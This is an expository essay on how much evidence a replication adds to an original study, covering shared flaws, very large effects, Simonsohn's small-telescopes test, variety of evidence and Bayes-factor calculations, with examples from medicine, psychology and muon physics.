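In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) analysed 18,368 trials of treatments that had each been tested in at least five trials. The median treatment had an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Using a simulated copy of the data, they found that trials with significant results overstated the effect in their own patients by 0.21 standard deviations, and the treatment's average effect across similar trials by 0.41. The second error is larger because true effects differ between trials, typically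 by about half their size. A bigger original study would not remove the error due to these differences, because it would only measure more precisely how well the treatment worked in one setting.

Original studies don't always exaggerate effects. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found no evidence of exaggeration, with replications and originals reporting effects of about the same size on average. We would expect this if those originals had high power, since the winner's curse almost disappears in high-powered studies. But *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found that small trials reported odds ratios about 15% more favourable on average than large trials of the same treatments, and 19% more favourable when the small trials were published before the first large one.

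### Effects too large for bias to explain

Now suppose naps improved recall by 2 standard deviations, roughly the difference in height between men and women. A randomly chosen napper would recall more than a randomly chosen non-napper 92% of the time, compared with 56% if the effect were 0.2 standard deviations. A study with only ten people per group would have about 99% power. If the claim were 99.9% likely to be true after the original study, a benchmark replication would provide only 0.002 bits of information on average.

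Even when chance is no longer a serious explanation for a result, a flaw in the study could be, if it could produce a large enough error. Suppose the worst plausible bias in nap research, from nappers trying harder or scorers being generous, is 0.2 standard deviations. A study with 200 people per group has a standard error of 0.1, so an estimate of 0.3 standard deviations is three standard errors from zero and looks convincing. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.1, or one standard error, which could easily be chance. If the estimate is 2, subtracting the bias leaves 1.8, or 18 standard errors.

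Some evidence suggests that 0.2 is a realistic size for such a bias. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* compared 47 preliminary studies with the larger trials that followed them, looking for features that might inflate the effect in a small study but be dropped from a large one. When the larger trial removed such a feature, the effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. When the larger trial kept it, the effect fell by 0.19, and when neither study had it, by 0.24. The differences between these averages imply that the bias contributed roughly 0.14 to 0.19. The results varied widely by feature, and some biases were much larger.

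Ordinary bias has a limited size, but fraud and gross errors do not. The earlier flaw model can include them. Let g be the chance that a real effect would give an estimate as large as the one reported, and let b now be the chance that a flawed study would. With f as the chance of a flaw, and chance ruled out, the Bayes factor is

[(1 − f) × g + f × b] / (f × b)

Suppose f is 0.2 and only one flawed study in a thousand would give an estimate of 2. If half of all real effects of this kind are that large, the Bayes factor is about 2,000, and the original has done nearly all the work. If only one real effect in a thousand is that large, it is 5. A huge estimate is therefore strong evidence only where huge effects are reasonably common. (This does not count implausibility twice. The prior is about whether naps help at all, and g is about how much they would help if they did.)

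Some medical treatments have effects large enough to be convincing without a replication. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. If the bead had been stuck for two hours and came out within ten seconds of treatment, the rate of removal was about 1,440 times higher with treatment than without. In the one published series of cases, this "mother's kiss" worked for 15 of 19 children. A second series could measure the failure rate more precisely, but hardly anyone would need it to believe that the technique can work.

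Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a treatment probably works if its rate ratio is above 10 and the p-value is below 0.01, even without a randomised trial. They base this on simulations in which only implausibly strong biases produced ratios beyond 5 to 10. By contrast, non-randomised studies misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the ratios were only around 2. They acknowledge that the threshold of 10 is a judgement, and they intend it for effects that are quickly visible against a stable background.

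### Very large effects in first trials

Unlike the mother's kiss, most very large effects in the medical literature shrink when more trials are done. In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis searched 85,002 comparisons in the Cochrane database for trials with a significant odds ratio of at least 5. (The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other.) In 9.7% of the comparisons, the first published trial had an effect this large. In a sample of these topics that they examined closely, 90% of the effects became smaller once later trials were included. The median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20, or from about 1.4 to 0.8 standard deviations by a common conversion.

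The combined figure includes the first trial, so the effect in the later trials alone was probably even smaller. Still, 4.20 is a large effect. Many of these treatments seem to have worked, though much less well than the first trial suggested.

The first trials were so small that a few events could change their results a lot. The median number of events, such as deaths or recoveries, was 18. If a trial with fifty patients per group has 15 recoveries with treatment and 3 without, the odds ratio is 6.7. If three of the recoveries in the treatment group had occurred in the other group instead, the odds ratio would have been 2.3.

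In a stricter follow-up, *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues found only 44 cases that met their criteria, in which a trial reported a very large effect and a large trial was run later. The large trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it found no significant effect in the same direction. When the first trial's p-value was below 0.001, the large trial found a significant effect in the same direction in 19 of 21 cases. When the p-value was weaker, it did so in only 6 of 23, even though those first trials had also reported very large effects. The exact rates are uncertain, because there were few cases and large trials may have been more likely where doctors had doubts, but the difference is too big to ignore.

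### Telling the cases apart

A reader who sees a very large effect can first check how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero and from the largest plausible bias. An odds ratio of 12 with a p-value of 0.04 is a warning sign, because an estimate that large barely reaches significance only if the study is very noisy.

A precise result can still come from a small bias. Chance could not explain Mrs Stewart's score, but she was right only about five percentage points more often than a guesser, and a small leak of information could account for that. It helps if the effect is visible in the raw data, without statistics. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug that doctors gave to patients with a particular type of rectal cancer. The doctors could no longer find a tumour in any of the first 12 patients. This is hard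 to explain as a small bias. Testing more patients would still help to measure the effect, because a drug that worked for 75% of patients would have about a 3% chance of working for all 12.

Plausibility matters most when an effect is neither precisely estimated nor visible. Gelman and Carlin suggest comparing a claim with the largest well-established effects. Heavy smoking, for example, shortens life by about 8 years. A 2013 study estimated that a policy that increased air pollution in part of China had shortened lives by 5.5 years, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.2. Gelman and Carlin thought most of that interval was implausible and that future researchers should plan for a much smaller effect. Gelman adds that many large effects on the same outcome would make it vary widely. If hormones, sports results and subliminal images each moved votes by many percentage points, voters' opinions would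 swing far more than they do in polls.

These checks can conflict, and a new kind of treatment may have no good comparison. If the original estimate passes all of them, a replication adds little beyond refining the size of the effect. The replication should count for much more if the original estimate is imprecise and implausible, as in the beauty survey, provided that the replication is large enough.

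### Could the original have seen it?

When a replication finds a much smaller effect, we can ask whether the original study could have detected an effect that small. *Small Telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) turned this question into a test. The title suggests an astronomer who reports a new planet after looking through a small telescope. If a bigger telescope shows that any planet there must be too faint for the small one to detect, the first sighting was not good evidence, whether or not a faint planet exists.

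The test first finds the effect size that the original study had 33% power to detect, meaning the study was twice as likely to miss such an effect as to find it. For the nap study, with fifty people per group, that effect is 0.30. The test then checks, at the one-sided 5% level, whether the replication can rule out an effect that large. The calculation uses only the original's sample size, not its estimate, so the winner's curse cannot affect it.

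| People per group in the replication | Replication's estimate | Significantly above zero? | Upper limit | Rules out 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | No | 0.38 | No |
| 125 | 0.15 | No | 0.36 | No |
| 125 | 0.05 | No | 0.26 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.17 | Yes |

By the usual standard, the three smaller replications all failed. The test shows that only one of them contradicts the original, while the other two were too noisy to support a conclusion. *Small telescopes* presents this distinction as a way to protect true findings from weak replications. The test also shows that a replication can be statistically significant and still undermine the original, as in the last row.

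A replication with fifty people per group would need an estimate below zero to rule out 0.30. Simonsohn therefore recommends 2.5 times the original sample. With 125 people per group, the replication has about a 78% chance of ruling out 0.30 if naps do nothing. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* notes that replicators who base their sample size on the original's inflated estimate will have less power than they planned.

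The 33% figure is a convention, and another value would change the threshold. The test often agrees with Bayesian methods. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that the two gave closely correlated results for the Reproducibility Project, and that both found about 30% of its replications inconclusive.

### The same direction, but much smaller

A replication that confirms the direction of an effect but finds it much smaller can make one version of a claim more likely and another less likely. Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking estimates towards zero before interpreting them. If true effects in a field vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the best estimate after one study is

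τ² / (τ² + SE²) × the study's estimate

With τ and the standard error both at 0.2, an original estimate of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25. This gives a 96% chance that naps help and a 14% chance that they help by at least 0.4. If an equally large replication then finds 0.2, which is not significant, the best estimate barely moves, from 0.25 to 0.23. The chance that naps help rises to 98%, and the chance that they help by at least 0.4 falls to 7%. The replication would look like a failure to a reader who had believed the original figure of 0.5, but it is roughly what a reader who had shrunk that figure would expect.

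A replication much larger than the original can provide most of the evidence. In the last row of the table, the replication had a thousand people per group and gave an estimate of 0.10. If we compare a true effect of 0.1 with no effect, the original's estimate of 0.5 has a Bayes factor of about 3 (1.6 bits), and the replication's has a Bayes factor of about 12 (3.6 bits). The original estimate was in the right direction, but the study had only 8% power to detect an effect this small.

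How much a smaller effect weakens the claim depends on what the claim is used for. With the same standard deviation of 4 words as before, the original study found that napping added two words, and the replication found less than half a word. The replication supports a theory that predicts only that sleep helps memory, but it removes most of the reason for a school to schedule naps. The smaller effect is also easier to explain away. A bias of 0.2 was too small to account for an estimate of 0.5, but it could account for all of an effect of 0.1, however many people took part.

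## Check what the two studies share

A second study can rule out a bias only if it doesn't have the same bias. Suppose two nap studies use the same scoring program. There is a 20% chance that the program has a bug that always produces a positive result, and otherwise both are sound benchmark studies. The chance that the original is positive is 0.84 if naps help and 0.24 if they don't, a Bayes factor of 3.5. The chance that both studies are positive is

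0.8 × 0.80² + 0.2 = 0.712 if naps help

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 = 0.202 if they don't

The ratio is 3.52, so the replication multiplied the odds by only 1.01. If the second team had written its own program, with an independent 20% risk of such a bug, a successful replication would have multiplied the odds by another 3.5. A claim that starts at 10% probability rises to 28% after the original study. A successful replication leaves it at 28% if the program is shared, but raises it to 58% if the program is new.

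If naps do nothing, 20 of every 24 positive original results come from the bug, and the bug is certain to produce a second positive result because the replication uses the same program. The replication is therefore about as likely to succeed if naps do nothing (84%) as if they help (85%).

A failed replication would be almost as uninformative. It would count against naps, but it would also show that the program has no bug, which would make the original result more credible. These effects nearly cancel, so the odds would fall only to 0.96 times their previous value. We therefore know before seeing any data that we will learn almost nothing about naps from this replication.

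Most pairs of studies share some possible flaws and not others. Let c be the probability that the replication matches the original exactly, flawed if the original is flawed and sound if it is sound. Otherwise it has an independent 20% risk. (This makes c the correlation between the flaws.)

| c | Bayes factor of two positive results | Replication multiplies the odds by | Weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
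| 0 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 bits |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 bits |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.01 | 0.01 bits |

Even a small overlap matters. When c is 0.1, the replication loses almost a fifth of its weight.

### When every result is positive

Suppose ten teams use the shared program and all ten get a positive result. If the program works and naps help, each study has 80% power, so the chance of ten positive results is only 11%. If the program has the bug, all ten results are certain to be positive. Together, the ten results have a Bayes factor of 1.4, lower than the original study's 3.5 alone.

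*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this effect with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. Archaeologists test the pot for a trace element found in British clay, and they repeat the test because each result is wrong 30% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the potter added the element during manufacture, in which case each test is positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made.

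| Tests, all positive | Probability that the pot is British | Probability that the potter added the element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 7% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | 62% | 75% |

With more positive tests, the probability that the pot is British falls towards 50%. An ordinary British pot should test negative some of the time, so an unbroken run of positives suggests that the additive is causing them. Eight positive results out of ten would give a 99% chance that the pot is British, making them more convincing than ten out of ten.

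Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, using experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect about half the time. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that nearly everyone picks the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They also cite a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that a defendant was acquitted if all the judges voted to convict.

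These figures depend on a simple model in which a process is either sound or badly biased. If the test still worked a little on pots with the additive, enough results would identify their origin. Confidence falls as positive results accumulate only if the flaw produces them more reliably than a real effect does. If a bug gave a random answer in each study, positive half the time, a long run of positive results would be evidence against the bug.

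*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* (Francis, Tanzman and Matthews, 2014) examined 18 articles that each reported at least four studies. In 15 of them, the studies succeeded more often than expected from their effects and sample sizes. Even if an effect were real, four studies with 50% power would all succeed only 6% of the time. Francis and colleagues suggest that researchers may have left out failures or used unsuitable analyses, or that the theory may not have followed from the data. Adding up the weights of such studies as if they were independent would exaggerate the evidence.

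### How many replications are there really?

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, give a formula for the number of independent replications that a series is worth. A theory about naps and memory leaves many choices open, such as the word list and the length of the nap. Suppose every replication in a series makes the same choices and so has the same chance of success. Other choices would have given a different chance. Let ρ measure how much this chance varies, from 0 if the choices make no difference to 1 if they make success either certain or impossible. With μ for the average chance of success over all possible choices, the success rate among m replications has a variance of

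μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Independent replications would have a variance of μ(1 − μ) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of replications = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, the 100 replications of the Reproducibility Project are worth about 9 independent ones, and SCORE's 274 are worth about 10. At that value, no series could be worth more than 10, however long. Buzbas and Devezer compare this to reading one thermometer many times. Averaging the readings gives a precise figure for what that thermometer shows, but doesn't reveal whether it runs hot.

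By this formula, an original and one replication are worth 2/(1 + ρ) studies, or 1.3 if ρ is 0.5. The earlier table gives nearly the same answer when c is 0.5, with a combined weight 1.36 times that of the original alone. This agreement is partly luck, since the two methods disagree for ten positive studies that use the same scoring program. The formula gives an effective number of 1 when ρ is 1, but the studies' combined weight is less than a third of the original's.

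The formula also has limits that Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge. They regard its assumptions as unrealistic for large replication projects, where each laboratory makes its own choices. If those choices are independent, so are the results, and 100 replications count as 100. No one can estimate ρ from a list of successes and failures with one result per experiment, so the value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula describes how precisely we know the average success rate, not whether a claim is true.

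To get a more realistic value of ρ, Buzbas and Devezer used the effect sizes from Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment where thinking about death made American students favour a pro-American writer over an anti-American one. Only one laboratory replicated the result. The central estimate of ρ was 0.37, at which the 17 replications would count as about 2.4 independent ones. At 0.175, the lower end of the estimate's range, they would count as 4.5.

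The organisers randomly assigned some laboratories to follow advice from the original authors and others to design their own version from the published description. The advice was meant to make the experiments more alike. The results suggest less variation among the laboratories that received it, but the probability that this is true is only 79%.

How much a shared procedure matters depends on the claim being tested. If a hundred studies use the same word list, they are a hundred tests of whether naps help people remember that list, but far fewer tests of whether naps help memory in general.

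### What two studies can share

A scoring program is only one of the things that two teams can share.

| Shared by both studies | An error that could affect both | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| People | A scorer gives nappers the benefit of the doubt | Use new scorers who don't know who napped |
| Materials | The word list happens to suit the nappers | Draw up a new list |
| Apparatus | A faulty timer gives nappers longer to recall words | Use a different timer, or test the old one |
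| Analysis code | A bug adds points to nappers' scores | Have someone write a new program from the description |
| Expectations | Both teams hope that naps help | Run the study jointly with a sceptic |

A shared part can matter even if it is unlikely to fail. Gunn and colleagues give an example from encryption, which often needs large prime numbers. In a standard test, a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round. After 64 rounds, its chance of having passed them all should be no more than 1 in 2¹²⁸. But every round runs on the same computer. Gunn and colleagues estimate about a 1 in 4 trillion chance that, over a month, a memory error will make an unprotected computer accept every number. After 21 rounds, this is a bigger risk than an error in the test itself. More rounds on the same computer cannot reduce that risk, but running the test on a second computer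 could.

Researchers' expectations can influence a replication even when a new team runs it. Laws (2016), in *Psychology, replication & beyond*, quotes the psychologist David Bakan, who warned about 50 years earlier that researchers who repeat their own work are influenced by what they have already found. Bakan also warned that those who repeat other people's work may be too willing to accept the earlier result, or may want to prove it wrong. But a new team's expectations are less likely to push in the same direction as the original team's.

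### When the original authors replicate their own work

Two studies tend to agree more often when the same people ran them. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the history of 100 leading psychology journals and examined 500 articles in detail. They found that replications were significantly less likely to succeed when they shared no authors with the original study. According to Yong (2012), in *Psychologists do some soul-searching*, 92% of replications by the original authors succeeded, compared with 65% of those by an independent group. The original authors carried out about half of the replications.

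Bias or skill could explain this gap. The original authors may know unwritten details, such as how to keep nappers from being woken. If independent replications have 80% power, their 65% success rate implies that 80% of the claims were true. Original authors who never missed a real effect would then succeed only 81% of the time. For skill alone to explain 92%, more than nine in ten claims would have to be true, and independent teams would have to detect only about 70% of the real effects while the original authors detected all of them. That is hard to believe in a field whose studies usually have low power.

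This calculation assumes that both groups replicated similar claims and published whatever they found. But independent teams may prefer to test claims they doubt, while original authors may continue only with effects that seem to work. The original authors can also leave a failed replication out of their paper.

Education research suggests that this last kind of selection matters. AERA's *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014) summarises a later study by Makel and Plucker that separated replications by where they appeared.

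| Who replicated the finding, and where | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original authors, in the same article | 89% |
| At least one original author, in a new article | 71% |
| A completely new team | 54% |

About half of the total gap appears between the first two rows, even though both involve an original author. We would expect this if authors seldom publish a finding alongside their own failure to replicate it. Other differences could also contribute, because a new article may have new co-authors, new volunteers and a different procedure.

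The exact figures are also uncertain. Makel and colleagues searched databases for the word "replication" and its variants. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* found that this method misses more than 80% of the articles whose authors describe a replication, so the 500 articles may not be typical. Independent teams may have become more common since then. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* reviewed articles from 2018 and 2019 and found that only 9% of 177 replications and reanalyses shared an author with the original study.

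Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, found that Reproducibility Project findings already replicated inside the original paper were no more likely to replicate independently. If these internal replications had been sound and fully reported, they should have helped to pick out the true findings. But if the authors chose analyses selectively or left out failures in the first study, they probably did so in the second as well. By contrast, Grant, Snook and Button (2025), in *Replication, a Hallmark of Good Science*, simulated the research process and found that independent replication was most likely to succeed when the original author had already replicated the finding once. The simulation shows how much an author's own replication can add under assumed conditions, and Kunert's result suggests that psychologists' published ones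 added less.

A shared author is therefore a reason to look more closely, and how much less the replication should count depends on what else the studies share. A preregistered replication in a separate paper, with new scorers and new code, may share little with the original except the author's skill and hopes. One reported in the original paper, with the same code and the same freedom to choose analyses, may add almost no evidence.

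### The muon's magnetism

In physics, building a completely separate experiment can be very expensive. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons and behave like tiny magnets. The strength of the magnet depends on a number called g, which would be exactly 2 in the simplest theory. Brief interactions with other particles make g slightly larger. If the measured excess over 2 differs from the calculated one, undiscovered particles may be responsible.

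An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment to within 0.54 parts per million. Improved calculations widened the gap between this result and the theoretical prediction to about 3.5 standard deviations, according to Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*. Physicists then repeated the measurement at Fermilab, near Chicago, using the same magnet, a ring about 14 metres across, which they had moved from Brookhaven in 2013. But they made major improvements to the beam lines, the system that injects muons into the ring, and the detectors for the beam, the decaying muons and the magnetic field.

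Fermilab's first result agreed with Brookhaven's and was slightly more precise. The agreement made chance a poor explanation for Brookhaven's measurement and counted against faults in the parts that the Fermilab team had replaced. Sharing the magnet was less of a problem because the team mapped its field again with its own probes, which should have revealed any irregularities.

The shared method is a more serious concern. Both experiments stored muons at the "magic momentum," where the electric fields that focus the beam do not affect the muons' spin. The muons vary slightly in momentum, so the analysis needs corrections. If physicists had misunderstood how muons behave in such a ring, both results could have been wrong in the same way.

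The Fermilab team took more precautions with its analysis. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how five groups analysed the data using several methods. Each group added a secret offset to its results so that no group could adjust its work to match the others. Physicists outside the team had also hidden the exact setting of the clock. When the groups compared results, they found small problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average, and correcting them changed those two results by a few parts per billion. These precautions protected against errors from shared code and expectations, but all five groups used the same data, so a detector fault could still have affected all their results.

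A different method would provide a stronger check. The planned Muon g−2/EDM experiment at J-PARC, in Japan, will use slower muons and a much smaller magnet, with no electric focusing, so an error specific to the magic-momentum method would not affect it. If its result agreed with Fermilab's to a similar precision, it would rule out flaws that further runs at Fermilab could not.

Brookhaven's result is no longer precise enough to check Fermilab's. Fermilab's final uncertainty is 0.127 parts per million, while the difference between the two laboratories' results has an uncertainty of about 0.55 parts per million. An error several times larger than Fermilab's stated uncertainty could therefore go unnoticed.

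Physicists also compared both experiments' results with the same theoretical prediction, so measuring the muon again could not reveal a mistake in that prediction. In 2025 theorists revised it, and the new value agrees with the measurements within its uncertainty. The replication had confirmed how magnetic the muon is, but the claim about undiscovered particles also needed an independent check of the theory.

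### The same procedure or a different one?

A direct replication tests whether the original result came from chance or selection, but it repeats any flaw in the procedure. A conceptual replication, which uses a different procedure, can also test for those flaws. If it fails, though, the claim may be false or the new procedure may be a poor test of it.

Suppose the original nap team reported the best of five memory tests, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that nappers rested in a quiet room while the others watched a film, and that there is a 10% chance that this difference alone always produces a positive result. If the claim that sleep helps memory starts out 10% likely, the original study's positive result raises it to 27%.

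A direct replication uses one test, named in advance, but keeps the quiet room and the film. A conceptual replication compares how well nappers and people who rest awake remember a route. It has an independent 10% risk of a flaw that always produces a positive result. There is also a 30% chance that the route task would fail to show a real benefit of sleep.

| Replication | Odds multiplied by, if positive | Odds multiplied by, if negative | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
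|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.3 | 0.28 | 45% | 9% |
| Conceptual | 4.3 | 0.45 | 61% | 14% |

With the chosen risks, the conceptual replication provides more evidence than the direct one if it succeeds and less if it fails. But if the new task were much more likely to miss a real effect, even its success would be weaker evidence than a successful direct replication.

After a successful direct replication, selection is a much less likely explanation, but the chance that the quiet room produces a positive result by itself is 55%. A second successful direct replication would lower the claim's probability from 45% to 43%, for the same reason that too many positive tests count against the pot. A successful conceptual replication would raise it to 78%.

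People who study replication often prefer the direct kind because its failures are easier to interpret. Laws points out that a failed conceptual replication has few clear implications for the original, since the procedures differ in so many ways. Those who repeated Bem's precognition experiment followed his instructions closely for a similar reason. An article about their work in The Psychologist warned that any differences would give supporters of the original a way to explain a failure. This is a good argument when the aim is to challenge a published result, but it doesn't make a successful direct replication any better at detecting a flaw in the procedure.

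### Can replication find hidden flaws?

Uljana Feest, who also doubts the value of direct replication, thinks that changing the procedure doesn't solve the problem. As Sikorski and Andreoletti explain, her argument starts with researchers' judgments about which details matter. A team may ignore the laboratory's temperature, for example, when temperature is what produces the effect. Replicators who make the same judgment can repeat the mistake without knowing it. To design a good conceptual replication, they would need to understand which variables matter and what their concepts cover, and psychologists often don't. Feest would rather have researchers suggest possible systematic errors and test for them directly.

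Sikorski and Andreoletti reply that any experiment might have an unnoticed confounding variable, so if this possibility made conceptual replications worthless, it would make original experiments worthless too. They also defend direct replication in psychology, where large projects have given good reason to doubt many published findings. If we are unsure whether a result was an accident, repeating the procedure is useful even if it cannot show why the procedure works.

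Both sides are right about different cases. A direct replication can add a lot of evidence when we mainly suspect chance or selection, as with the best of five memory tests. If we mainly suspect a flaw in the procedure, it may multiply the odds by little more than 1, which is nearly the result Feest describes.

Feest's proposal also fits well with replication. A team could repeat the nap study but have the other group rest in the same quiet room, and change nothing else. Sikorski and Andreoletti recommend studies of this intermediate kind for finding out whether a detail matters. If the effect disappears, the changed detail is the obvious explanation, although chance is still possible. But each such study tests only a flaw that somebody has thought of, while a completely different procedure may also avoid flaws that nobody has suspected.

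### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers call the idea that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly the variety-of-evidence thesis. Allan Franklin and Colin Howson gave a Bayesian argument for it in 1984. If e₁ and e₂ are the two results and h is the claim, then

P(h | e₁, e₂) / P(h | e₁) = P(e₂ | h, e₁) / P(e₂ | e₁)

The second result raises the claim's probability most when the claim makes it very likely but we would not otherwise have expected it. Once an experiment has worked, we expect it to work again, whether or not the claim is true. In the scoring-program example, after the positive original, a replication had an 84% chance of success if it used the shared program and 41% if it used a new one. If naps help, the chance was about 85% with either program. Success with the new program was therefore more surprising, and raised the probability that naps help by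 more.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the thesis can fail. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives positive results at random. Suppose a memory test has a 30% chance of being perfect and otherwise gives a positive result 20% of the time, whatever the truth. Two positive results from the same test then have a Bayes factor of 11.7, compared with 9.9 for two positive results from different tests of this kind.

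The same test wins because its second success is also evidence that it works. A useless test would give two positive results only 4% of the time. With r for the chance that a test is reliable and a for the chance that a useless one gives a positive result, using the same test twice provides more evidence when

r / (1 − r) < 1 − 2a

This requires r and a both to be below one half, meaning that the test is probably useless and that a useless test would give a positive result less than half the time.

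François Claveau objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. If a useless test has a 20% chance of always giving positive results and an 80% chance of always giving negative ones, using it twice gives a Bayes factor of only 3.1, while two independent tests still give 9.9. Complete independence then always provides stronger evidence than complete dependence. But Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence does not always strengthen the evidence.

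Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes made the model more realistic by allowing reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to give the wrong answer only some of the time. They pointed out that in Bovens and Hartmann's model a long run of agreement from one instrument never becomes suspicious, whereas it does with the Roman pot. The thesis can still fail in Osimani and Landes's model, but under a narrower range of conditions. It holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are strongly biased. In separate work, Landes used entropy to measure how varied a body of evidence is, and again found that the thesis holds in many models but not all.

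The biased models are usually the better guide to an original study and its replication. We are considering a replication because the original was positive, and a positive result makes a flaw that often produces positive results more likely than one that seldom does. A procedure that avoids the suspected flaw is therefore a better test than repeating the original procedure. Bovens and Hartmann's case is more relevant when the main doubt is whether an instrument measures anything at all. With an untried memory test, for example, it makes sense to check first that it gives the same answer twice.

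## Calculate what a replication has added

Suppose the original nap study found that naps improved recall by 0.5 standard deviations (standard error 0.2), and the replication found an improvement of 0.2 (standard error 0.1). Those standard errors correspond to about 50 people per group in the original and 200 in the replication.

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* catalogues 50 ways to compare two such results, according to *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026). Most replicators use one of these, which is to check whether both studies led to the same conclusion about statistical significance. The review cites a survey of psychology replications published in 2013, in which replicators judged success this way in 44 of 50 cases. For the nap pair, results from the main methods range from clear success to almost no evidence, largely because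 the methods are designed to answer different questions.

### Significance and pooling

Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives z = 2.5 for the original and z = 2.0 for the replication, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.046. Both estimates are significant and in the same direction, so by the usual rule the replication succeeded. If its estimate had been 0.19 instead of 0.20, it would have failed by the same rule, although the evidence would be almost the same.

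The two estimates differ by 0.3, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.22. They are only 1.3 standard errors apart, so both could easily come from the same true effect.

If so, we can pool them, giving each estimate a weight of one over its squared standard error:

pooled estimate = (25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2) / 125 = 0.26

The pooled standard error is 1/√125, or 0.089, so z is 2.9 and p is 0.004. If a journal published the original study because its result was significant, the pooled estimate includes a fifth of the original study's overestimate of the effect.

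A strong original result also makes it easier for the pooled result to be significant. The replication needs to find an effect of only 0.094, though on its own that estimate would be less than one standard error from zero. If naps have no effect, a replication of this size has a 17% chance of finding an effect at least that large.

Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, took real original studies and calculated how often the pooled result would count as a success if a replication twice as large found no effect. It would for 13 of 17 originals from SCORE and 31 of 73 from the Reproducibility Project.

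How much harm this does depends on how selectively journals publish. *How best to quantify replication success?* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2021) simulated thousands of original studies and replications. When journals published only significant originals, 40.5% of the practically zero effects counted as successes under pooling, compared with 6.2% when success meant that the replication itself was significant. When journals published everything, the figures were 5.9% and 2.8%. Pooling detected slightly more of the real effects, and its Bayesian version performed best overall when journals published at least a quarter of insignificant results. The real effects averaged half a standard deviation, so almost every method found them easily.

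Pooling can also hide a disagreement between studies. Alongi and colleagues invented two pairs of studies, each giving about an 80% chance that the average effect was larger than 0.1. The estimates were 0.79 and 0.39 in one pair, but 1.0 and −0.11 in the other. The wider gap could mean that something went wrong in one study or that the effect depends on circumstances.

### What each study adds

The benchmark Bayes factors assumed an effect of a known size. The claim that naps have some effect leaves the size open, so we have to say which sizes are plausible. Suppose that, if there is an effect, it comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation τ of 0.5. The Bayes factor of an estimate is then

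√[SE² / (SE² + τ²)] × exp[(z² / 2) × τ² / (SE² + τ²)]

For the original study, the square root is 0.371 and the exponential is 14.8, and multiplying them gives 5.5. The replication on its own gives 1.3. For both studies together, we put the pooled z and standard error into the same formula and get 10.6.

| Order | First study | Second study multiplies this by | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first | 5.5 (2.5 bits) | 1.9 (0.9 bits) | 10.6 (3.4 bits) |
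| Replication first | 1.3 (0.4 bits) | 7.9 (3.0 bits) | 10.6 (3.4 bits) |

A claim that starts at 10% rises to 38% after the original study and 54% after the replication. In the reverse order, it rises to 13% and then to the same 54%.

Each study adds more when it comes second because the first has narrowed the range of plausible effects. Before any data, the claim allowed for effects between about −1 and 1, so any particular result was improbable. After the original study, the claim predicts a replication estimate of about 0.43, give or take 0.21. If the claim is true, a result of 0.2 is now about 1.4 times as probable as it was before the original study. Its probability if naps do nothing has not changed, so the replication's Bayes factor rises from 1.3 to 1.9.

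The original study's Bayes factor also grows by a factor of 1.4 if we count it second, because the combined Bayes factor is the same in either order. The gain comes from having both studies, but counting them in chronological order credits all of it to the replication. To compare the studies fairly, we should evaluate each one alone or each one as if it came second. Either way, the original's Bayes factor is about four times the replication's.

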